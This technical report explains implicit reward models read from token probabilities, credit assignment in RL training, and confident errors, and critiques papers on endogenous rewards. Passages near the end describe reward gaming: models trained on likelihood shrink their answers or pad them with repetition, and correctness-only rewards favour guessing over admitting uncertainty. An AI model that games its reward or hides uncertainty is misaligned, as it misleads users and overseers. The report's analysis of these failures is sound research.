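# Implicit Reward Models from Language Model Token Probabilities, and How They Assign Credit

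## Token probabilities, rewards and the problem of assigning credit

An implicit reward model scores text using only the probabilities a language model gives to the text's tokens, with no separate scoring head. A language model produces these probabilities whenever it generates or processes text, so the reward takes little extra compute. It gives one number per token, whereas most rewards in language model training are one number for a whole response. Researchers use implicit reward models to rank responses, to train models, and to work out which parts of a long answer made it right or wrong. But a probability measures how likely a model is to write something, and a model can be very likely to write something false.

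### From logits to log-likelihood

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each one and dividing by the total. If $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$ after the text $s$, then

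$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit changes nothing. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the logits at each position can therefore be shifted by any constant, which matters to anyone who wants to treat them as scores. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the network again.

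We will use a small example with invented numbers throughout. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. When the city's name comes next, the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.6, Canberra 0.3, and everything else a combined 0.1. (Each name counts as one token here.) Sydney's logit therefore exceeds Canberra's by ln(0.6/0.3) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The probability of a longer response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this factorization as the basis of nearly all modern language models. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, so practitioners take logarithms, and the product becomes a sum. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ of $T$ tokens and a model $\pi$, the log-likelihood is

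$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Log-likelihoods are zero or negative, and values nearer zero mean more probable text. Sydney gets −0.51 and Canberra −1.20, so raw log-likelihood ranks the wrong city first. Length also distorts the ranking. Fifty tokens with probability 0.5 each have a total log-likelihood of about −35, while 500 tokens with probability 0.9 each total about −53, so the longer response scores worse although each of its tokens is far more probable. Dividing by the number of tokens is a common remedy.

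Token probabilities fail to track truth because of how models are pretrained. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the network to maximize the log-likelihood of a huge body of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) observe in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. A web page that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital counts as much as one that correctly names Canberra.

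### Reward models and the reference model

A reward is a number that measures how good a response is. For some tasks, a program can compare the final answer with a known one, or run the generated code against tests, and return an outcome label of right or wrong. Most requests to a chatbot can't be checked this way, but people can still pick the better of two responses. Developers therefore use such comparisons to train an explicit reward model, usually a language model with a small added output layer that scores a response. Wang and colleagues report that for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the developers broke the rankings into pairs.

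To learn scores from pairs one needs a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a judge picks response $y_1$ over $y_2$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are each preferred with probability 0.5, and a response whose score is 1.39 higher is preferred with probability 0.8. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible under this rule. The scores have no natural zero, because adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted probabilities.

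Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses earn more reward. The model in training is the policy, a rule for choosing the next token. Because a reward model only approximates what people want, a policy that chases the score without restraint tends to find text that scores well and reads badly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a copy of the policy from before training:

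$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of the log-ratio $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference model. Wang and colleagues note that the penalty becomes very large for text to which the reference model assigns almost no probability, which keeps the policy from collapsing into high-scoring gibberish.

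Suppose the reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for anything else, and training swaps the probabilities of Canberra and Sydney. The expected reward rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the divergence is 0.21, so the gain in reward exceeds the divergence penalty for any $\beta$ below about 1.44. Suppose instead that training goes wrong, perhaps because the labelers thought Sydney was the capital, and Sydney's probability rises to 0.9.

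| Model | Sydney: probability | Canberra: probability | Sydney: log-ratio | Canberra: log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| After good training | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.69 | +0.69 |
| After bad training | 0.9 | at most 0.1 | +0.41 | −1.10 or lower |

The log-ratio subtracts the reference model's log-probability, leaving only the change that training made. This can help even when training is incomplete. If training had only lowered Sydney's probability to 0.5 and raised Canberra's to 0.4, raw log-likelihood would still rank Sydney first, while the log-ratio would already favor Canberra (+0.29 against −0.18). But if training makes a wrong answer more likely, the log-ratio rewards that answer.

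The KL penalty has become less common. Lambert reports that many projects that train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers have turned it off entirely. Anyone who kept a copy of the starting model can still compute the log-ratio after training, although no term in the objective limited it during training.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

So far, this report has treated a response as a single object with a single score. To discuss individual tokens, researchers use the vocabulary of sequential decision problems. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms in the usual way. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added to the end, so the only randomness comes from sampling the tokens. The reward is zero at every position except the last,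 where it is the score for the whole response.

Two quantities follow. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected final reward if the policy continues from there. The advantage of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice at the same point. Since appending a token changes the state in a fully predictable way, the advantage of any token before the last is just the change in value that it brings:

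$$A(s_t, a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

For the last token, the final reward replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. With a reward of 1 for Canberra, the state just before the city's name has a value of 0.3 under the reference model. If the response ends with the name, writing Canberra has an advantage of +0.7 and writing Sydney has one of −0.3. Sydney is more probable but has the negative advantage, which is possible because advantage measures how a choice changes the expected reward, not how often the policy makes it.

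After bad training, the gap between the two is wider still. The policy now almost always fails from this state, so the state's value is at most 0.1 and the advantage of Sydney is between −0.1 and zero. The advantage is this close to zero because the policy makes the error nearly every time, so the error is hardly worse than the policy's average.

Reinforcement learning algorithms weight each token's update by its advantage, raising the log-probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering it for tokens with a negative one. If the advantages are wrong, the update changes token probabilities in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount, even when the score is correct.

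### One score for thousands of tokens

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each token or step contributed to the outcome. It gets harder as responses get longer, because the whole response receives only a single mark of right or wrong. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a response to a grade-school mathematics problem has about 500 tokens, and one to a hard competition problem can have more than 30,000. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averages about 23,000 tokens per response on the AIME 2025 competition.

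The final score alone does not determine how to divide credit among the tokens. A wrong answer may follow from one misplaced minus sign after 400 correct tokens, or from a bad plan in the opening line. A correct answer may include a long detour that contributed nothing. Any set of token rewards that adds up to the final score fits it equally well. Comparisons between responses have the same problem. When Rafailov and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry model for individual tokens, the probability of a preference depends only on the sum of token rewards in each response, so very different divisions can predict exactly the same choices.

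Evidence also suggests that the true division of credit is very uneven. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated a model's chance of success before and after each step of its solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Most steps barely changed that chance. In one example, only a single step mattered, and after it the model always reached the correct answer.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that DeepSeek introduced, gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it does not identify such steps. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, then computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, each token in those two gets +1.73 and each token in the other six gets −0.58, even if it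 belongs to a sound intermediate step.

This can still work, because a token that has no bearing on the outcome appears in both right and wrong responses, and over enough samples the updates that raise and lower its probability roughly cancel. They also add noise, which grows with response length. The problem is worse when all the responses in a group are wrong, because every advantage is then zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. In the Australian example, a group of eight responses from the reference model contains no "Canberra" about 6% of the time, and after bad training this rises to at least 43%.

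An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the value at every token, which in principle solves the credit assignment problem. But in tests by Kazemnejad and colleagues, for most of the training run, the second network performed close to chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

*VinePPO* instead measures value directly. It stops a response at some point, has the policy finish it many times, and averages the rewards. This Monte Carlo estimate needs no second network, because a program can restart generation from any point by feeding the partial text back in. The estimate is right on average but noisy. If the true chance of success is one half, the default of nine continuations gives a standard error of 0.17, and reducing that to 0.03 takes about 256 continuations.

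Sampling nine continuations from every token of a 1,000-token response means generating 9,000 continuations, or about 4.5 million tokens if each continuation averages 500. Kazemnejad and colleagues avoid most of this computation by estimating value only between reasoning steps and giving every token in a step the same advantage. Even so, each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for a model with 7 billion parameters and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. Better credit assignment more than made up for the slower iterations. Both models reached PPO's best accuracy in less wall-clock time, the larger in about two thirds of the time PPO took and the smaller in a third. These are small models tested on school and competition mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and responses of 20,000 tokens would require much more computation.

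A step's value also differs from its correctness. A false step may not lower the chance of success if the policy reliably corrects its own errors, and a valid step can lead to a point from which the policy cannot complete the solution. Process reward models, which score individual steps as well as the final result, may estimate either value or correctness, depending on their training labels.

### Four ways to read a reward from probabilities

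Computing a probability for every token takes only one pass through a network, so token probabilities are an appealing substitute for this sampling. There are four main ways to turn them into a reward.

Using raw likelihood as a reward requires one model and one prompt, but no labels. Each token's reward is its log-probability or, in some methods, a quantity computed from the underlying logits. This reward does not distinguish what is true from what is merely common in the training text.

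Computing the log-ratio of a trained model's probabilities to its reference model's requires both models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is based on this log-ratio. It trains a policy on pairs of responses, and it rearranges the KL-penalized objective algebraically so that no separate reward model is needed. Because a response's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens, the log-ratio splits into a reward for each token. Experiments have to test whether these rewards match each token's real contribution.

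Another method judges a model's reasoning by the likelihood of a known answer. The model writes some reasoning, and the reward is the log-likelihood of the correct answer placed after it. If a passage about where the Australian parliament sits raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.3 to 0.8 (invented figures again), the log-likelihood of the answer rises from −1.20 to −0.22, and the passage gets the credit. This method requires a known answer and gives a single score for the reasoning as a whole.

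The last method uses one model to score the same response under two prompts, an ordinary one and one with extra information, such as the correct answer. The reward for each token is the log-ratio of its probability with the extra information to its probability without it. If the prompt includes the correct answer, the probability of "Sydney" might fall from 0.6 to 0.02, which gives a reward of −3.40 at the token where the response went wrong.

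## Reading a reward from an ordinary model's logits

Treating likelihood as a reward has a formal derivation. *Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a model to predict the next token also solves a problem of finding a reward function. Anyone with access to the model's logits can compute that reward without labels or further training. Li and colleagues call it the endogenous reward.

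### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that explains an expert's recorded behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximizes a given reward. Many rewards can explain the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behavior, because it makes every policy equally good.

The maximum-entropy version of the problem narrows the choice by assuming that the expert wants both reward and variety. The expert maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus, which is a coefficient $\alpha$ times the entropy $H$ of its choices. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. Such an expert takes better actions more often, but does not always take the best one. With $\pi_E$ for the expert's policy, the objective is

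$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big]$$

The inner step finds the policy that does best under a given reward, and the outer step finds the reward under which the expert outperforms that policy by the most.

Taken literally, this means training a new policy every time the reward changes. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid this with a method called inverse soft Q-learning, which they tested on simulated robots and video games. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus the best score available afterwards. Let the soft value $V_Q(s)$ be the best score available from $s$, including the entropy bonus. (The value defined earlier has no bonus, and assumes that the current policy continues.) The best policy then satisfies three equations:

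$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V_Q(s_{t+1})$$

$$V_Q(s) = \alpha \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

$$\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V_Q(s)$$

The third equation makes the policy a softmax over the Q-values, and rearranging the first equation gives the reward. The function $Q$ therefore determines both the policy and the reward, so the algorithm only has to learn $Q$.

### Why the logits are a solution

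The same equations hold for text generation. For any reward, the competing policy's best score is the soft value of the prompt, $V_Q(s_1)$. The quantity to maximize for one training text of $T$ tokens is therefore its total reward minus $V_Q(s_1)$. Replacing each reward with $Q(s_t,a_t) - V_Q(s_{t+1})$ gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V_Q(s_{t+1})\big] - V_Q(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V_Q(s_t)\big] = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

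The first equality holds because both sides subtract the soft value of each state once, and the soft value after the last token is zero. The second follows from the equation for the policy. The final expression is $\alpha$ times the log-likelihood of the text, which next-token training maximizes. A language model's probabilities are a softmax over its logits, so the logits can serve as $Q$, with $\alpha = 1$ for a model that samples from its unmodified probabilities.

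Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already connected the two objectives for language models. They used the connection to design a new way of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues use it to extract a reward from a model that already exists. Substituting the logits into the first equation gives the reward for a token:

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) = \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V_Q(s_t) - V_Q(s_{t+1})$$

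This is the scaled log-probability of the token, plus the soft value before it, minus the soft value after it. Over a whole response, each soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first:

$$\hat r(y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V_Q(x)$$

$V_Q(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The endogenous reward therefore ranks whole responses the same way raw log-likelihood does, with Sydney above Canberra and a bias against long answers.

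### The division among tokens is not determined

The token rewards include soft values as estimates of how promising the text is before and after each token. This makes the token rewards look more informative than the total, but next-token training does not determine the soft values. Adding a constant to every logit at one position raises the soft value there by the same amount without changing the probabilities.

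Suppose a model answers "It's Sydney", with probability 0.8 for the first token and 0.6 for the second. The soft value is 3 before the first token and 2 before the second, and $\alpha$ is 1. We then add 5 to every logit at the second position.

| | Reward for "It's" | Reward for "Sydney" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.78 | 1.49 | 2.27 |
| After adding 5 to the logits before "Sydney" | −4.22 | 6.49 | 2.27 |

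The two models generate text with the same probabilities and have the same training loss, but one gives "It's" a small reward and the other a large penalty. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the endogenous reward, describes the logits and the optimal Q-function as identical, but the derivation shows only that the logits are one of infinitely many solutions.

The original method did not have this problem. Garg and colleagues penalize the size of the rewards and prove that the solution is unique when the penalty is strongly convex, as a squared penalty is. Wulfmeier and colleagues write the full objective as next-token training plus the square of each token's reward. Setting the weight of the squared term to zero gives ordinary training, which therefore lacks the term that would determine how to divide the reward.

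Li and colleagues observe that the soft-value terms are a form of potential-based shaping, which changes the rewards without changing which policy is optimal. This guarantee applies to the result of perfect optimization and does not help identify which token caused an error.

### What the theorems assume

Li and colleagues prove two theorems about the endogenous reward. Both assume that the training text was written by an expert whose policy maximizes the true reward $r^*$ plus an entropy bonus. The algebra above then applies to the expert, so the expert's probability of writing a response is proportional to $e^{r^*(y)/\alpha}$. Under this assumption, more common responses have higher true reward by definition. For example, if the writers of the training text name Sydney twice as often as Canberra, Sydney's true reward must be higher by $\alpha \ln 2$.

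This is reasonable for the robots. Garg and colleagues' demonstrations came from experts that scored highly on a known reward. On one task, a simulated hopping robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Web text comes from millions of authors who have different aims and are sometimes mistaken. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reward itself for output that fits its learned patterns but is false or harmful.

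Their first theorem concerns preferences between two responses to the same prompt. It compares the Bradley-Terry probabilities under the true reward with those under the endogenous reward, and bounds the difference:

$$\big|P_{r^*}(y_1 \succ y_2) - P_{\hat r}(y_1 \succ y_2)\big| \le \frac{\alpha H \varepsilon}{2}$$

In this formula, $H$ is the length of the responses, not the entropy, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between the expert's log-probability and the model's across all tokens and contexts.

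Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative once $\alpha H \varepsilon$ reaches 2. With $\alpha = 1$ and a response of 500 tokens, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.004. The model would have to match the expert's probabilities to within 0.4%, even for the rarest tokens in the most unusual contexts. At 23,000 tokens, it would have to match them to within about 0.009%. If the model gives a single token half the probability it should have in a single context, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.69, and the bound is uninformative for any response of three tokens or more. Choosing a smaller $\alpha$ shrinks the bound, but it also shrinks the differences in reward, so every preference probability approaches 1/2. The actual error may be far smaller than this worst case, but only experiments can establish that.

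### Whether reinforcement learning on this reward helps

The second theorem bounds how far a policy's true reward can fall short of the expert's. An imitator's mistakes can compound, because one bad token makes the next mistake more likely. The bound is a multiple of $H^2\varepsilon$ for the original model and a multiple of $H\varepsilon$ for a policy that maximizes the endogenous reward. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning reduces the dependence on length from quadratic to linear, and describe this as the first theoretical proof that reinforcement learning works for language models.

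The result depends on a change of objective. The endogenous reward comes from a problem with an entropy bonus, in which the original model is already the optimal policy for its own reward, so reinforcement learning with the same bonus would leave the model unchanged. Li and colleagues use this argument to explain why a second round of training would gain nothing, but with the bonus in place it applies to the first round too. It doesn't apply to their theorem because training there maximizes expected reward alone, without the bonus.

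Without the bonus, the optimal policy always gives the most probable response. In the Australian example, it answers Sydney every time, and accuracy falls from 30% to zero. A KL penalty with a small coefficient softens this only slightly. Li and colleagues use 0.01 in their experiment. With that coefficient and $\alpha = 1$, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective raises each response's original probability to the power 101 before rescaling. A real training run moves toward this optimum but stops well short of it.

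The gain also does not depend on correcting errors. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the model is a perfect copy of the expert, yet maximizing the reward still changes it. The new policy earns at least as much true reward as the expert, because the expert gave up some reward for variety and the theorem does not count variety. The theorem also compares only upper limits on the two policies' shortfalls, so it cannot show by itself that the trained policy beats the original. And the linear bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5 (again with $\alpha = 1$), which requires every token's probability to be within a factor of 1.65 of the correct value in every context. This requirement is much looser than the first theorem's, but still hard to meet with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

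### Li and colleagues' experiments

In their experiments, Li and colleagues multiply each token's reward by a weight before summing. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% or 7% per token because, they reason, early tokens influence later ones. This limits the penalty for long answers, but it also means that the soft values no longer cancel, so the arbitrary constants in the logits can affect which response scores higher.

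The first test is RM-Bench, a set of response pairs for checking whether reward models can detect subtle differences in content without being biased by style. The model is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In this test, the weights shrink by 7% per token down to a minimum of 0.03, so the first 49 tokens of a 500-token response carry about half the total weight. Li and colleagues also used the model as a judge in three ways, asking it whether a response is good, which of two responses is better, or what score from 1 to 10 a response deserves. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the main methods ranked correctly.

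| Method | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Same model, probability of "Yes" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Same model, comparing two responses | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
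| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

Scoring from 1 to 10 did worst, with an average of 44.2. The endogenous reward matches trained reward models without any preference data, which is striking, although its lead over Skywork is only 0.1 points. (A plain mean of the four domain scores would give 71.5 against 70.1.) Its advantage comes entirely from chat. Both trained models in the table do better on mathematics and code, and the endogenous reward performs at chance on the hard pairs.

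On Multifaceted-Bench, which covers a wide range of user preferences, the endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, against 56.9% for the best of the three judges. It also responds to instructions. It ranked 76.9% of academic pairs correctly when the system prompt described academic preferences, but only 30.4% when the prompt described entertainment preferences.

For the reinforcement learning test, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics, with a frozen copy of the same model supplying the reward. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on the AIME 2024 competition to 10.7 on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems.

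The reward probably did not achieve this by recognizing correct solutions. The weights in this run shrink by 5% per token with no minimum, so the first 100 tokens carry more than 99% of the total weight. An answer at token 500 has less than a billionth of the weight of the first token. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. Making the model stick to its most probable way of answering could produce that improvement without judging correctness. Sampling from the original model at a very low temperature, which also favors probable text, would be a useful comparison, but Li and colleagues report its results only at a temperature of 0.6.

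### A later test on choosing answers

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the reward more directly on mathematics, comparing it with four reward models trained on solutions marked right or wrong. Each method picked one of 4, 16 or 64 sampled solutions as the best. With Qwen3-8B, the endogenous reward picked a correct solution 40.5% of the time on average, compared with 46.7% to 47.3% for the other four methods. It also came last on the three smaller models, which had 0.6 to 3 billion parameters.

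More candidates did not help it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its accuracy with Qwen3-8B was 60.6% with 4 candidates, 61.0% with 16 and 57.6% with 64. Every other method did better with 64 than with 4. A larger pool contains more correct solutions, but it is also more likely to contain a wrong one that is highly probable.

Gao and colleagues also measured how well each method locates the first wrong step in a solution, using F1, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. With Qwen3-8B, the endogenous reward scored 30.8, while the other methods scored 42.2 to 45.6. On the two smallest models it beat two or three of the trained methods, but only because their scores were much lower there. Its score stayed between 28.8 and 30.8 on all four models, so a more capable model was hardly any better at finding errors this way.

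The comparison favors the other methods, because they were trained on marked solutions and this one was not. It still counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that the endogenous reward could make a separate reward-modeling stage obsolete, at least for mathematics and models of this size.

### Asking the model whether an answer is right

One judge in the RM-Bench comparison also uses token probabilities. Its prompt contains the question, the response and a request for a verdict on whether the response is good, and its reward is the probability of "Yes". Li and colleagues present this verifier as a special case of their formula, in which "Yes" is a one-token response to that prompt. The endogenous reward of "Yes" is $\alpha \log \pi(\text{Yes})$ plus the soft value of the prompt.

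The theory fits the verifier less closely than it appears to. When two ordinary responses are compared, the soft value of the prompt cancels because both responses follow the same prompt. The verifier's prompt includes the candidate answer, so the soft value differs between candidates and doesn't cancel. Li and colleagues drop it without comment. Their first theorem doesn't cover this comparison either, because it concerns two responses to one prompt, and the verifier compares one response, "Yes", across two prompts.

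Raw likelihood measures how probable it is that someone would write this answer after this question, whereas the verifier measures how probable a favorable verdict is once the answer has been given. In an invented example, a model might give Sydney a probability of 0.6 as the answer to a question about Australia's capital, yet give "Yes" only 0.2 when asked whether Sydney is correct. This could happen if the training text contains many casual mentions of Sydney as the capital, while passages that discuss whether it is the capital mostly deny it. The verifier's score also isn't summed over the answer's tokens, so an unusual but correct phrasing doesn't in itself lower it. The score is still a likelihood, though, and a model that gives a false answer high probability can give "Yes" an equally high probability.

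Which reading works better seems to depend on the test. On RM-Bench, the endogenous reward beat the verifier by 5.6 points. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, found the opposite with the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model. (Li is also the first author of *Generalist Reward Models*.) Their benchmark pairs each prompt with four responses in different styles, only one of which suits the request. The verifier ranked 66.8% of pairs correctly, the endogenous reward 61.3%, and the best trained reward model 70.0%. For picking the best of all four responses, where chance is 25%, the scores in the same order were 43.8%, 37.2% and 49.2%. Zhou and Li computed the endogenous reward from discounted log-probabilities alone, without the soft values, so the two studies tested slightly different quantities.

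*TOPReward* (2026) extends the verifier to robotics. It gives a video-capable model a recording of a robot and the statement that the robot completes a certain task, then uses the probability of the word "True" as the reward. Putting the prompt in the standard chat format, instead of plain text for the model to continue, could substantially reduce performance.

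## When a model is confident and wrong

A confident error is a wrong token or response that a model gives high probability. If the reward is likelihood, the error gets a higher reward than the correct answer, and training on that reward makes the error even more likely. Several groups have nonetheless trained models using only the model's own confidence as the reward, and accuracy rose, at least for a while.

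### Why likely text can be bad text

The simplest cause of a confident error is a falsehood that is common in the training text. If most casual mentions of Australia's capital name Sydney, a model that imitates the text perfectly will give Sydney a higher probability than Canberra, and more training on the same text won't change that.

A model can give the correct answer most of its probability and still rank a wrong response first, because the correct answer's probability is divided among many wordings. Suppose "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" have probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15 as complete responses, while "Sydney" has 0.35 and everything else shares 0.10. The three correct responses total 0.55, but the most probable single response is "Sydney". Longer answers have far more possible wordings, so each wording gets a smaller share of the probability.

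Summed log-likelihood favors short responses, so it can also rank a wrong answer first. The one-word answer "Sydney" is about 14 times as probable as a 30-token explanation that ends with Canberra and whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports this bias in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained with the probability of its whole response as the reward. The model's answers shrank until they were too brief.

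Dividing by length removes this bias but creates another, because language models give repeated text very high probability. Suppose a sentence averages −1.20 per token the first time and −0.05 each time it is repeated. One copy scores −1.20, while ten copies in a row score −0.17. When He and colleagues rewarded average log-likelihood instead, the same model padded its responses with repetition.

Text generation researchers knew of both biases by about 2019. Searching for the most probable output made translations too short or even empty, and it made open-ended text dull and repetitive. Sampling tokens from the model's probabilities avoids much of this during generation, but the biases return when likelihood is used as a reward.

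### How often models make confident errors

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.7 are right. Even a calibrated model makes some confident errors, since one in ten of its answers at 0.9 is wrong. The question is whether a model makes more of these errors than its probabilities imply, and whether they can be detected from the probabilities.

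In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured confident wrong answers from models that can give the right one. They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. A model counted as knowing an answer if it gave that answer consistently over six attempts. The researchers then put the questions in two other settings. In one, the user writes like a child who wants help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. In these settings, the models got some questions wrong despite knowing the answers.

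For each measure of certainty, Simhi and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored above the threshold. This held for the probability of the answer's first token, for the gap between the two most probable tokens, and for semantic entropy, a measure based on agreement among sampled answers.

Confident errors recur on the same questions more often than chance would predict. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error in either setting produced one in both, compared with a 4% overlap for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was as certain of its wrong answers as the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly more so.

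The researchers picked prompts that provoke mistakes and left out questions that a model gets wrong under every wording, so the 10% to 40% figure is not an overall rate of confident errors. The Sydney example would be left out if the model always preferred that answer. *HACK* (2025) also distinguishes errors that come from missing or false knowledge from errors that a rewording provokes, and it too concentrates on the second kind.

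Semantic entropy is an attempt to solve the paraphrase problem. A program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and adds up the probabilities in each group $c$. It then computes the entropy over groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

High semantic entropy means that the model's answers disagree. In the paraphrase example, grouping answers by meaning correctly puts Canberra ahead of Sydney, by 0.55 to 0.35. But semantic entropy misses an error that the model repeats. With Sydney at 0.6, Canberra at 0.3 and one other answer at 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. If bad training raises Sydney to 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for Canberra, the entropy drops to 0.33, so a detector that flags high entropy becomes less likely to flag the error as the model makes it more often. Simhi and colleagues also tested methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low. All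 of them let many confident errors through, and the one that relied on the diversity of sampled answers did worst.

Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its token probabilities less trustworthy. About 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues note that this agrees with OpenAI's earlier report that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after such training.

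The evidence on reinforcement learning alone is thinner. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, cite studies that found overconfidence both in pretrained models and in models trained with reinforcement learning. That doesn't establish that reinforcement learning makes overconfidence worse, and their own work concerns the confidence that a model states in words, which can differ from its token probabilities. There is a plausible reason to expect harm, though. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, and an honest "I don't know" earns nothing. (Rewards that also score calibration can remove this incentive.)

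### Confidence as the only reward

Despite these problems, confidence is an attractive reward for reinforcement learning because you can compute it without knowing the correct answers. In the table, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response, $p_t$ is the model's distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at position $t$, $U$ is the uniform distribution, and $H$ is entropy.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
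| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\lvert V\rvert}\sum_t\sum_{v \in V} \log\big(\lvert V\rvert\, p_t(v)\big)$ |
| Negative token-level entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ |
| Average log-likelihood ("trajectory-level entropy") | $\frac{1}{T}\log \pi(y \mid x)$ |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among the samples, otherwise 0 |

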